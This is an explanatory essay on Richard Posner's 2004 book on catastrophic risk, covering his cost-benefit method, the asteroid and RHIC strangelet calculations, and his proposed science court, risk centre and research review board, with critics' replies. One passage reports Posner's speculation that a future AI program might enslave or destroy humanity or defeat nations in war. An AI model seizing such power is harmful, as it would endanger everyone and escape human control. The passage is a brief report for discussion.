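# Richard Posner's policy proposals for catastrophic risk in Catastrophe: Risk and Response

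## Why Posner thought catastrophic risks needed new institutions

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (Oxford University Press, 2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that law and government were badly equipped for catastrophic risks. He used the term for risks of very low or unknown probability that could, at worst, end advanced civilization or the human race. He proposed scientific training for lawyers, a court for scientific disputes, a national centre to assess the risks, a board with power to forbid dangerous research, international agencies, and limits on access to dangerous science. Some of these proposals resemble measures that governments now debate for artificial intelligence (AI), though this does not show that anybody took the ideas from Posner.

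Posner was a founder of law and economics, the field that applies economic theory to legal rules and institutions. He sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, one level below the Supreme Court, from 1981 to 2017 and wrote about 3,300 opinions. He died on 10 November 2026, aged 87 (University of Chicago Law School, 2026). He approached catastrophic risk as an economist of law, repeatedly asking how much society spends to avoid these disasters and whether that is enough.

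### The risks he chose

Posner sorted catastrophes into natural ones, scientific accidents, unintended effects of productive activity, and deliberate attacks. In his review *The Big One*, the law professor Edward Parson (2007) noted that Posner examined one example from each group at length. The natural catastrophe is an asteroid strike. A ten-kilometre asteroid would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight. The scientific accident involves the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State. Its collisions might conceivably produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into matter of its own kind, and Posner calculated whether the machine was worth that risk. The unintended effect is abrupt climate change, as distinct from gradual warming, and the deliberate attack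 uses an engineered disease.

Posner excluded earthquakes and volcanoes as too small. He also set aside natural pandemics because a germ that kills its host too quickly spreads badly, so natural selection favours limited lethality. Michael Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, a law-review note that follows the book page by page, found Posner's cutoff too rigid and asked why an event that killed a quarter of humanity should fall below it. The objection has some force because Posner's own main asteroid calculation concerns an event of that size.

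AI was among the risks Posner considered and put aside. On pages 41 and 42 of the book, he argued that chess is a model of war and computers had beaten the world champion at it, so robots several generations later might beat any nation in a real war. He added that a program might enslave or destroy the human race. Posner conceded that the chess analogy was imperfect. He was reassured that the obstacle to building a machine with the capability of a human brain was software, not hardware, and he thought the danger was decades away.

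Stone thought Posner overestimated the obstacle, citing Alan Turing's view that every feature of the brain relevant to thought could run as a computer program, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that machines would reason by 2030 or 2040. Turing's point shows at most that the software is possible, not that it is near, but events since have supported Stone's doubt more than Posner's confidence. In a blog review, *Catastrophe*, Peter McCluskey (2005) regretted that AI got so little space. He guessed that this was because a specialist in law and economics had little to add to what looked like an engineering problem. Stone, however, read Posner's institutional and educational reforms as partly an answer to AI.

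### Why so little was being done

In *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, the book's second chapter, Posner argued that the dangers were growing, citing apocalyptic terrorism and the speed of scientific advance. Between 1980 and 2000, American employment in science and engineering grew by 4.9 percent a year, more than four times the rate for employment as a whole. He gave several explanations for why precautions had not kept up.

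Posner thought scientific illiteracy was one reason catastrophic risks needed new institutions. He cited survey results showing that only a third of American adults knew what a molecule was and that 39 percent believed astrology was scientific. He suspected that most Americans valued science as another form of magic. He argued that people who think of science that way overestimate its benefits and underestimate its dangers.

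Posner also wrote that people stop paying attention to warnings after enough false alarms. Stone repeats his example of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned on television in January 1991 that burning oil fields in the Gulf War could bring crop failures like those of 1816, the "year without a summer". Those failures did not happen.

Accounts of Posner's view of science fiction differ. According to WBUR's radio interview page *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he warned that it lulls people because the disasters in it often do not happen. Stone took him to mean that films such as *Armageddon* and *The Matrix* sometimes inflate the risks. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests how both accounts could be right. On its reading of Posner, people can easily picture these disasters because they have seen them in films, but they have trouble with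 the probabilities, especially when there is no historical record from which to estimate a frequency. So a film can make an asteroid vivid without making it more credible. In a talk summarized by Resources for the Future in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner used the term "imagination cost" to describe how such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

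Stone noticed that this argument fits poorly with Posner's earlier work. Posner had criticised behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from rational choice, and had once written that rats are at least as rational as human beings. In *Catastrophe*, he relied on human irrationality for much of his explanation.

The remaining causes do not depend on irrationality. Posner set them out after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 in a Project Syndicate article, *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, and again in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. An event with a probability of 1 percent a year has a little under a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years, and about a 4 percent chance within a four-year term of office. A politician who does nothing about it will probably have left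 office before it happens. Officials also have many matters to attend to, so they ignore those that fall below some threshold of attention. Where a risk is regional or global, small and poor countries may wait for large ones to pay, and the large ones may hold back to avoid rewarding them for waiting. Many poor countries have weak or corrupt governments that cannot take even worthwhile precautions, and well-run poor countries will still spend less per head on safety than rich ones.

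Bad incentives are a stronger reason for new institutions than ignorance is. Teaching might cure ignorance, but even a senator who fully understood the risk from asteroids would face the same electoral incentives. McCluskey mainly complained that Posner's remedies did little to change the bad incentives, and he made only a partial exception for the proposed national risk centre.

### Expected cost and the asteroid calculation

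To claim that society neglects a risk, one needs some idea of what the right amount of attention would be. Posner's measure was expected cost, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

C = P × L

Posner used the tsunami as his example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). If a wave that kills 250,000 people comes once a century on average, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Warning sirens and public education are worth having if they cut this toll substantially at moderate cost. Moving everybody away from the coast is mostly not worthwhile, because the annual cost of protection must be compared with the expected annual loss rather than the total loss.

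Expressing the loss in money requires a dollar value for lives. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks. By this method, someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values his life at $7 million.

Often nobody knows P, the probability of a disaster. For such cases Posner proposed inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what the government spends on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is roughly the probability that the spending implies, much as one might infer a probability from an insurance premium. A government that spends $1 billion a year to avert a loss of $100 billion is acting as if the annual chance were 1 in 100. If independent estimates put the chance far higher, that suggests the government is spending too little.

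Asteroids are the clearest application because independent estimates exist for them. Posner took from a British task force the figure of 1 in 250,000 for the annual probability of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people. He valued each life at $2 million, well below the figure used in the United States. This puts the loss from a strike at $3 quadrillion and the expected cost at $12 billion a year. The United States was spending about $3.9 million a year on cataloguing nearby objects, and other countries almost nothing, so the expected cost was about 3,000 times the spending. The two would be equal only if the annual probability of a strike were roughly 1 in 770 million.

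Posner priced human extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion, only a fifth of the price he put on a smaller asteroid strike that killed a quarter of humanity. He counted 12 billion lives, doubling the world's population as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each at $50,000. He used this reduced value for risks of death below about one in a million, on the ground that people accept very small risks for negligible benefits. Parson called the reduction Posner's strangest proposal and found none of the arguments for it persuasive. He added, fairly, that dropping it would only strengthen the case for spending more.

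### Objections to the method

Parson's more general objection is that inverse cost-benefit analysis compares totals, whereas the right level of spending depends on margins: what the next dollar buys. Suppose that spending E on prevention lowers the probability of a fixed loss L according to

P(E) = k × E^(−a)

where k is a constant and a measures how responsive the risk is to money. Society wants the smallest sum of spending and expected loss, E + P(E) × L. At that minimum, E/L equals a × P. Posner's ratio E/L therefore equals the true probability only when a is exactly 1. If a is one tenth, the best level of spending is a tenth of the expected loss that remains. If no available measure can reduce the risk, the right amount to spend is nothing, however terrible the disaster. And if a cheap measure would remove the risk altogether, the right amount may be far below the expected cost.

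Posner recognized that the right amount to spend on preventing a catastrophe can be far less than its expected cost. In the 2008 chapter he imagined a catastrophe with an expected cost of $10 billion. Spending $1 billion would reduce that to $500 million, but spending a second billion to remove the rest would be a bad investment. He therefore claimed only that a wide gap between the probability implied by current spending and the estimated probability is a clue that the spending may be at the wrong level.

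The calculation strongly suggests that more should be spent on asteroids. By Parson's formula, an extra dollar is well spent if a is greater than about 1 in 3,000, and it is hard to believe that a few more telescopes would do so little, provided that somebody also develops a way to deflect the asteroids they find. But the calculation does not show how much to spend on telescopes or deflection, or when to stop. Parson concluded that for all four risks, the method can support doing more but cannot determine how much more to do or which measures to expand.

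For bioterrorism, even the claim that the country should spend more depends on which defences are counted and whose estimate of the risk is used. Posner assumed an attack that kills 100 million Americans and valued the loss at $1 quadrillion. Federal spending of $2 billion a year then implied an annual probability of 1 in 500,000, which he thought too low. A reviewer for Reason magazine counted a wider range of defences and guessed that the implied probability was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That range overlaps with Parson's guess at the true annual probability, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

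The law professor Lisa Heinzerling took this kind of objection furthest. In the abstract of her article *The Accidental Environmentalist*, which the Center for Effective Government reprinted in *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), she observed that Posner himself admits unknowable probabilities, incalculable benefits and unresolved disputes over how much the future matters. She thought the work could be split into a very fine book on catastrophic risks and the limits of the fashionable methods, and a disappointing one that still relies on the methods the first undermines. Her criticism hardly applies to asteroids, but it fits climate change well, since Posner conceded that no one can assign a probability, high or low, to abrupt warming.

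Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, suggested a different rule for catastrophic risks to which regulators cannot assign probabilities: maximin, or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin avoids inventing probabilities, but it also ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, so a large enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. Posner called cost-benefit analysis an indispensable step, but left the decision to people who would have to understand the science and weigh things that are hard to price.

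The fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, considers who should be responsible for reducing them. Posner took modest comfort in thinking that the risk would be greater in several decades than it was in 2004, because this left time to prepare. He would not leave the preparation to scientists, but his first target was his own profession. He thought the law was contributing little, and he suspected that lawyers might even be increasing the danger by exaggerating how much a vigorous response to terrorism would harm civil liberties. According to Stone, Posner offered his policies as hypotheticals for discussion, not for immediate action, and admitted that he wrote less to persuade than to be accused.

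## Scientific training for lawyers and a science court

In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner asked that more lawyers, though not all, be comfortable with difficult scientific questions in the way that antitrust lawyers are with economics. He did not want them to become scientists. Few antitrust lawyers are economists, but most know some economics, work with economists, and understand that economic reasoning decides many of their cases. Posner thought this was enough for them to run the antitrust system "not perfectly but satisfactorily".

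The comparison with antitrust lawyers is less encouraging than it seems. Posner conceded that lawyers become comfortable with economics more easily than with the natural sciences, and law students already encounter economics in ordinary courses on accidents, bankruptcy or the environment. Antitrust lawyers also need only one outside discipline, whereas Posner's four main risks involve astronomy, particle physics, climate science and microbiology. A chemistry degree would do little to help a lawyer understand strangelets, though it might give her a sense of how scientists test a claim and when to distrust an expert.

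### The law school requirement

According to Stone, Posner suggested on page 203 of the book that law schools could require students to show proficiency in one of the natural sciences. The aim was to overcome a cultural barrier between law, which is concerned with action, and science, which is concerned with knowledge. The requirement was supposed to improve policy through the jobs that lawyers go on to hold. The Complete Review, a book-review website, noted that lawyers play a large part in all aspects of American policy-making. A student who learns to follow a risk assessment may therefore later draft a regulation that depends on one.

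In *Risky Business*, a review for Slate, the law professor Jeffrey Rosen (2004) mocked the requirement as a plan to produce polymaths like Posner. That is unfair, because the antitrust standard requires much less. Stone's criticism is harder to dismiss. He noted that Posner had earlier wanted to cut law school to two years, on the model of a business degree, and argued that a science requirement would make it longer. The requirement need not do so, since students could show proficiency with an undergraduate degree or an entrance test. But Stone was right that Posner offered no cost-benefit analysis of the change.

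American law schools were then admitting more than 40,000 students a year. If the science requirement cost each of them $10,000 in fees and delayed earnings, the total would exceed $400 million a year, about a hundred times what the United States was spending on its asteroid catalogue. Most of those students would never handle a case about a catastrophic risk, and Posner's own standard did not require that much training. If only some lawyers need to be comfortable with science, law schools could recruit more science graduates for far less money.

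### How the court would work

Posner also proposed a science court, which Stone describes from pages 209 to 213. It would be a trial court, and each judge would be educated in a physical science. Judges would volunteer for the cases, and lawyers could ask for a place on the science docket. The judge would decide the facts without a jury, after discussing the science at a round table with experts picked by "some neutral procedure". Courts in continental Europe work somewhat like this, with judges doing much of the questioning.

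In an ordinary American trial, each side hires its own experts, and Posner complained that lawyers coach them to help their side. Cross-examination is supposed to expose bad experts, but *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, an article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains why it may not. Experts usually know far more about their subject than the lawyer questioning them, and jurors and judges know even less than the lawyer. Lawyers pick some experts because they have survived cross-examination before, while a novice whose science is sound may get flustered.

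*Trials & tribulations*, also from the Academy, reports that some critics of the courts blame dishonest or self-interested experts, while others blame jurors, lawyers and judges who know too little science. Posner's design responds to both complaints by replacing the hired experts and changing who hears expert testimony.

Rosen described the court differently, as a body of experts that would review dangerous government research projects. This is wrong, because Posner's wording on page 213, which Stone quotes, describes a trial in which the judge is the "sole trier of fact" and discusses the science in the case before him. Rosen may have confused the court with the review board, which Posner proposed separately and which would have power to forbid research. A dispute over a government experiment could still reach the science court, but only if somebody sued.

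### Kantrowitz's earlier proposal

The best-known science court before Posner's had no power to decide lawsuits. Andrew Jurs's *Science Court* (2010) traces it to a 1967 article by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who called it an Institution for Scientific Judgment; the press named it the science court. In 1966 the legal scholar Harold Korn had found in the courts "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results", and Kantrowitz was similarly unhappy with how politicians got scientific advice. He distrusted advisory committees because their members had often already made up their minds and did not have to answer to anyone in public.

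Some decisions, such as whether to build a nuclear power station, combine a scientific question with a political or moral one. Kantrowitz called these mixed decisions and wanted to send only the scientific question to his institution. Scientists would argue opposing positions there before judges who were also scientists, but from outside the disputed field. The judges would report what the evidence showed, and elected officials would decide what to do.

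Kantrowitz kept the contest between opposing sides and gave the judging to scientists. Posner would have abolished the contest and left the decision to a lawyer who knew some science. His court would have issued binding judgments, while Kantrowitz's would only have advised.

Kantrowitz's plan was nearly tested. A presidential task force worked out a detailed version and presented it at a public forum in September 1976. One critic called the scheme "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable", and others found it authoritarian. The plan lost political support after the election that November. Supporters then hoped to use the procedure in a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but this never happened, and by 1980 few people took the idea seriously. Jurs wanted to revive part of it as a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the hardest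 technical cases. That court would be much closer to Posner's than to Kantrowitz's.

Nobody ran a full test of a science court, so the objections remain largely arguments about motive. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk researcher who reviewed Posner's book for Issues in Science and Technology, called Posner's view of such courts benign. He wrote that a cynic would suspect scientists of favouring courts in which they settle their own disputes by the methods they know best. McCluskey similarly expected Posner's version to lean toward policies that serve researchers.

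Posner's court is partly protected against this, because a judge makes the decision. But the judge would rely heavily on the scientists at the table, with no opposing lawyer to challenge them, and the outcome would depend largely on the "neutral procedure" for choosing them. On a question like the strangelet risk, most people who understand the physics well have some interest in seeing accelerators built. Kantrowitz's rule of taking judges from outside the disputed field seems a better safeguard, although outsiders would miss more of the detail. McCluskey preferred to keep the existing courts and have them weigh scientific papers by their citations and the standing of the journal, but there would be very few papers or citations for a risk that only a handful of people have studied.

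### Evidence from patent cases

Patent disputes are often highly technical, so patent law offers some evidence on specialist judges. Posner doubted that the Federal Circuit, the specialist federal court for patent appeals, was doing better than the generalist courts it replaced. McCluskey cited a book by Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner to argue that the court had done much worse, by letting special interests dominate the patent system. Jurs counted it among the successes of specialization. The Federal Circuit is an appeals court, however, and Posner wanted a trial court.

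The Patent Pilot Program, which Congress authorized for trial courts, is a closer match. Melissa Ritti's *Lack of patent specialists, once the norm, leaves US district courts an outlier* (2024) describes how judges in 13 federal district courts volunteered to hear patent cases, and how colleagues who had not volunteered could pass theirs on to them. Supporters in Congress hoped that experienced judges would make fewer mistakes and that the Federal Circuit would therefore overturn fewer of their decisions. More than 100 judges took part over about a decade and oversaw thousands of cases.

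The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, compared these cases with patent cases before other judges:

| Measure | Cases before pilot judges |
|---|---|
| Settlement | More likely |
| Time to trial | 15 percent faster on average |
| Appeal | Less likely |
| Outcome on appeal | Upheld or overturned at about the same rate |

The programme ended in 2021. The judges were evenly split on whether to extend it, and the courts' administrative office told Congress that there was no compelling evidence for making it permanent.

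The result on appeals is disappointing for anyone who expects specialization to make decisions more accurate, but it is weak evidence against Posner's proposal. The pilot tested only the part of his design in which judges volunteer. Its judges needed no scientific education, juries still sat, and each side still hired its own experts. The comparison was also imperfect because the judges had chosen patent work, the cases their colleagues gave up may have been unusual, and if more cases settle, those that reach appeal may be the harder ones. The pilot does suggest that enough judges would volunteer for a technical docket and that they would handle it faster.

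Patent cases also show what can happen when lawyers choose their court, as Posner would have let them do. Ritti reports that from 2021 to 2023, two Texas judges with a reputation for patent work oversaw 27.2 percent of all American patent litigation. One judge's share fell after his district began assigning cases at random. A science docket that lawyers could request could attract cases in the same way, and its judges might come to favour plaintiffs, who choose where to sue.

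The Seventh Amendment is an obstacle to Posner's ban on juries because it guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. Jamie Simpson of the Council for Innovation Promotion told Ritti that specialist courts would not remove the need for one. Both sides can agree to do without a jury, so the science court could work by consent, but a party with a weak scientific case would have good reason to refuse. Europe's Unified Patent Court, which does not face this obstacle, sits without juries, adds a technically qualified judge in complex cases, and usually reaches a decision in about a year.

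### Teaching the existing judges

American judges can already use part of Posner's method by appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Posner later recommended this in an article for the law journal The Green Bag. Litigation and Trial, a lawyer's blog, quotes his remark that few judges do it. This suggests that habit is a larger obstacle than the lack of a special court.

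Judges have had to learn more science since 1993, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that they must check whether expert testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Schachtman Law (2014), another lawyer's blog, credits the Federal Judicial Center's teaching with making most federal judges less willing to display their ignorance. It argues that diligent judges can handle the science, but that if they find it beyond them, they should say so and the country should reconsider science courts.

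The Center's main textbook is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, in which specialists explain fields such as statistics and epidemiology to judges. The fourth edition, published with the National Academies at the end of 2025, added chapters on AI and climate science. Republican state attorneys general objected that the climate chapter took sides on questions then before the courts, and the Center withdrew it in February 2026. This is a bad sign for Posner's neutral procedure, because officials who cannot agree on who should write a textbook chapter are unlikely to agree on who should sit at the round table when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

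### Risks that have not yet caused harm

Even a well-informed court can act only when someone brings a case. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. A one in ten million chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth is hard to fit into that rule. The threat of a suit for damages also does little to make people careful about the worst outcomes, because afterward there may be no plaintiff left alive and no defendant able to pay.

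Judges also have good reasons to be wary of speculative dangers. Reason's *Quoth the Maven* (1991) praised judges who didn't let "theoretical risk" or "future theoretical harm" sway them, even when communities in Florida and New York were frightened. This wariness protects people from baseless panics, but every risk in Posner's book was theoretical in this sense, so a judge who applied the same standard strictly would reject sound warnings as well as foolish ones.

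In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, the European accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might produce strangelets or black holes. The court dismissed the suit, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. Judges trained in physics might have understood his argument better, but the same rule would still have required them to dismiss the suit. Kantrowitz's science court could have considered the question without an injured plaintiff, but it could not have stopped the collider.

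## A national risk centre and a board to stop dangerous research

Posner also proposed two federal bodies that could act without waiting for a lawsuit. The first was a risk centre called the Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* describes a permanent advisory body of experts who would inform public debate, which fits the centre. The second was a board that would review research. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, by the physicist Joseph Kapusta (2008), quotes this proposal from page 221 of Posner's book. Congress would consider a law sending every research project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, to the board, which would forbid any project that it found would "create an undue risk to human survival".

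Posner did not specify in that sentence who would sit on the board or how large a risk is undue. On page 196, however, he hoped that "neutral experts" would weigh the costs and benefits of a planned upgrade to RHIC. He also conceded that the numbers for the upgrade might be too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As Stone explains, Posner fell back on the "tolerable windows" approach, which looks for a range of precautions that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. He therefore recommended postponing the upgrade while physicists did more research. A board that reasoned this way might delay projects more often than it banned them.

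There is a good case for keeping the centre and the board separate. McCluskey expected the centre to have its own interest in stressing the risks. That is useful in an adviser, because laboratories have the opposite interest. It is more worrying in a board that can forbid research, because the public would blame the board for allowing a disaster but not for preventing a discovery.

An episode from the 1970s shows how even a purely advisory permanent centre might have helped, at least by keeping records. Physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, could create a dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. In January 1978, several years after the first experiments, a committee discussed the question for a day and a half and agreed unanimously that this would not happen. Its members included the laboratory official who had convened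 it. Its report fills about a page, and when Kapusta later asked the director's office for a copy, the office had no record of it.

### How Brookhaven judged its own collider

The question arose again in 1999, when readers of Scientific American asked whether RHIC might produce a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He called strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", but thought a disaster implausible. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then appointed the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to assess the danger. They concluded that theory firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay RHIC.

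Posner objected that the laboratory had picked its own judges. He noted that each of the four either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for his theoretical work (p. 189). Eric Johnson, in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), adds that Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" while the panel was still working, and explained that the director could not ignore it without hurting the laboratory's reputation.

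Kapusta defended the panel. He said that the two experimentalists had, as far as he knew, never worked in the same collaboration, that the two theorists had never written a paper together, and that physicists enjoy finding fault with each other's calculations. But this shows only that the four were independent of one another, and all of them could still have wanted the collider to run.

The panel's main observational argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could start a runaway reaction, cosmic rays should have destroyed the Moon long ago. Its survival therefore puts an upper limit on the risk. Under one set of assumptions the panel's limit was about 1 in 10,000, and the panel wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". American regulators often act on a one in a million chance of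 killing a single person. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent complained, the panel recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable".

A team at CERN, the European laboratory, made a different mistake. It calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million a year and announced that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this limit allows a high chance that the Earth would be destroyed within that time. Johnson compares the team's claim to saying that a house on land that floods once a century is safe for a century.

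Both mistakes made the collider sound safer than the calculations did, as Posner's suspicion would predict, but they do not show that the risk was high. The CERN result fits his suspicion less well, because CERN was planning a similar experiment and might have gained from a delay at RHIC, yet its team also found the machine safe. The two groups also found weaknesses in each other's arguments. For example, the CERN team noted that a strangelet made on the Moon might break up against nuclei just below the surface before it could grow. If so, the Moon's survival would be weak evidence that the collider was safe.

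Posner cited a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero to organize such criticism. One team would attempt an objective assessment, and a second, the "red team", would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. This would suit the risk centre well, but it seems inconsistent with Posner's science court, where he wanted to get rid of experts who argue for a side.

### Was RHIC worth the risk?

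Posner assumed that RHIC would run for ten years and discounted future sums at 3 percent a year. Construction had cost $600 million and operation would cost $130 million a year, for a total of $1.7 billion in present value. He put the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in present value. Without counting the risk from strangelets, he therefore estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million.

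He then supposed that the chance of destroying the Earth was 1 in 10 million a year. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion (12 billion lives at $50,000 each), so the expected cost is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade. Subtracting that cost turns the gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million.

The result depends heavily on the probability. The gain disappears once the annual risk exceeds about 1 in 12.5 million, so Posner's figure is only just high enough to make the machine a net loss. According to Parson, Posner chose a value between the two teams' figures, using an early Brookhaven draft that gave 1 in 5 million a year. The Brookhaven team later revised this to 1 in 500,000. All of these figures were upper limits, so the true probability could be far lower or zero. Parson repeated the calculation with CERN's limit of 1 in 500 million, which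 reduced the cost of the risk to $10 million. The table applies the same arithmetic to the revised Brookhaven limit and to a more usual value of life.

| Annual chance of disaster | Value per life | Expected loss over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $500 million | Loss of $100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN limit) | $50,000 | $10 million | Gain of $390 million |
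| 1 in 500,000 (revised Brookhaven limit) | $50,000 | $10 billion | Loss of nearly $10 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN limit) | $5 million | $1 billion | Loss of $600 million |

So the value of life can also reverse the answer. Posner argued for his low figure partly by analogy with large risks. At $7 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth $7,000. Russian roulette is about 167 times as dangerous, but hardly anyone would play it for 167 times the money, roughly $1.2 million. Posner thought that if people demand disproportionately more money to take large risks, the value of life might also fall for tiny ones.

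Parson replied that the standard models used to explain Russian roulette also predict a constant value of life once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. Posner also noted that people tend to ignore very small risks, but they often exaggerate risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, as the risk from a strangelet is. Posner added that studies of the value of life do not cover such tiny risks. Such studies would be very difficult, because at $5 million a life a one in a million risk is worth only $5, and their absence is not evidence for a lower value.

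Parson seems right about this. If a life is valued at $5 million, a person would pay 50 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of death. At $50,000, he would pay half a cent. The smaller risk already lowers what he would pay, and Posner's adjustment lowers it a second time.

Stone reports that Posner used the calculation to argue for closing RHIC, at least temporarily, but by 2004 the $600 million for construction had been spent and could not be recovered. On Posner's own figures, each further year of operation brought $250 million in benefits and cost $130 million. The difference of $120 million is twice the expected loss of $60 million. A review board using his numbers should therefore have refused to let Brookhaven build the collider, but allowed it to run once it was built.

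The estimates of the benefits are no more certain than those of the risks. Posner later said that the true value of the benefits might be close to zero, and Parson noted that if they were $200 million a year, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no danger. Graham Allison, in a Washington Post review excerpted by The Complete Review, complained of "heroic but arbitrary assumptions". The complaint is fair for RHIC, where a reasonable change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion. The exercise did lead Posner to ask what the public was getting for its money, which the safety panel had no reason to ask.

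### A quarter of a century without disaster

Brookhaven kept RHIC running well past its planned ten years. It added collisions of copper and uranium nuclei and raised the collision rate far above the original design. Johnson found that by 2016 the laboratory had made no new safety assessment. Brookhaven shut the collider down in early 2026 to make way for an electron-ion collider.

The Earth's survival is weak evidence about a risk as small as the one Posner assumed. If the annual chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving 25 years would still have been 99.99975 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 25 safe years rule out only an annual risk above about 11 percent.

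Posner contrasted RHIC's first four years with stepping on an object that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a land mine. If the object does not explode, one has learned a lot. He argued that those four years did not falsify the very low probabilities of disaster that worried scientists had proposed. Stone objected that each safe year must lower the estimated risk under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Stone was right, but the reduction is negligible for a risk this small.

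The land mine may be a better comparison than Posner allowed. Kapusta pointed out that the uncertainty is largely about whether the laws of nature permit dangerous strangelets. If they did, and if RHIC produced such particles readily, the early runs would have been a real test. Even then, a strangelet could remain inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed its growth. Theory is more reassuring than the safety record, and Parson cites later work that strengthened the case that a runaway reaction is impossible.

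### Who should decide

One objection to Posner's plan is that it means rule by experts, a worry associated with Rosen's review in Slate. The essay *Democratising Risk* gives reason for this concern, urging scholars of human extinction to be open about the moral and factual assumptions in their risk analyses and to make their judgments more democratic. Posner's RHIC calculation contains many such assumptions, including the price of a life and the allowance for future generations. But in 1999 RHIC was already controlled by four experts whom the laboratory had chosen. A federal board would at least answer to a law that Congress had passed and could change.

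Parson's objection is more fundamental. With an asteroid, the problem is to find an inexpensive way to reduce the risk. The obvious way to avoid a strangelet is to give up a branch of physics, so people must decide how much risk they will accept for the sake of knowledge. Some regard the search for fundamental knowledge as one of humanity's noblest aims, while others would see giving it up as a sign of maturity. Money values for the benefits of research do not capture that disagreement, and Parson doubted that such a decision would ever depend on them. Individuals also cannot choose separately, because everybody shares the risk.

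This objection is strong against a board of scientists deciding alone what counts as "undue", but much weaker against the risk centre. Experts could estimate the danger and elected officials could decide whether to accept it, much as Kantrowitz wanted for his science court. Congress might also set the acceptable level of risk in advance and leave the board to apply it, though few legislators would want to vote on an acceptable chance of human extinction.

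Libertarians disliked the whole approach. A review that Mises Daily (2006) republished from the Journal of Libertarian Studies called the book perhaps Posner's "most statist work yet" and complained that his answer to every danger was more power for the state. The government needed no new power to stop funding RHIC, which would probably have closed it because it depended on public money. Posner made a similar point in the 2006 article that Johnson quotes, where he argued that without a good account of how such research benefits society, even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling argument against subsidizing it. Ending subsidies would do much less about frontier AI, which private companies largely pay for.

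### What later legal scholars took from Posner

Johnson's 2016 article draws directly on Posner's points about career stakes and subsidies to argue that federal agencies judge their own risky research badly. The Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, largely regulates its own safety. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over commercial nuclear power but very little over the government's own research. In the 1990s, studies by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended outside regulation of the department to remove an "inherent conflict of interest", but the effort stalled.

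Instead of Posner's review board, Johnson wanted generalist judges to review an agency's decision without deferring to it. Existing law makes this difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for injuries, provides only money after the harm and excludes decisions left to an agency's discretion. Judges would have an advantage over the board because they would have no budget or mission at stake, but they could act only when somebody sued. Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risks*, identifies a difficulty for both judges and boards. In most fields a regulator can ask for more information before deciding, but an experiment is worth doing only because nobody knows the result.

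None of this concerns AI. Posner is loosely linked to the literature on AI risk through his 2008 chapter, which appeared in the same volume as an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a global danger. Yudkowsky also attacked the RHIC safety report, calling it "a work of public relations", although he was not worried about accelerators.

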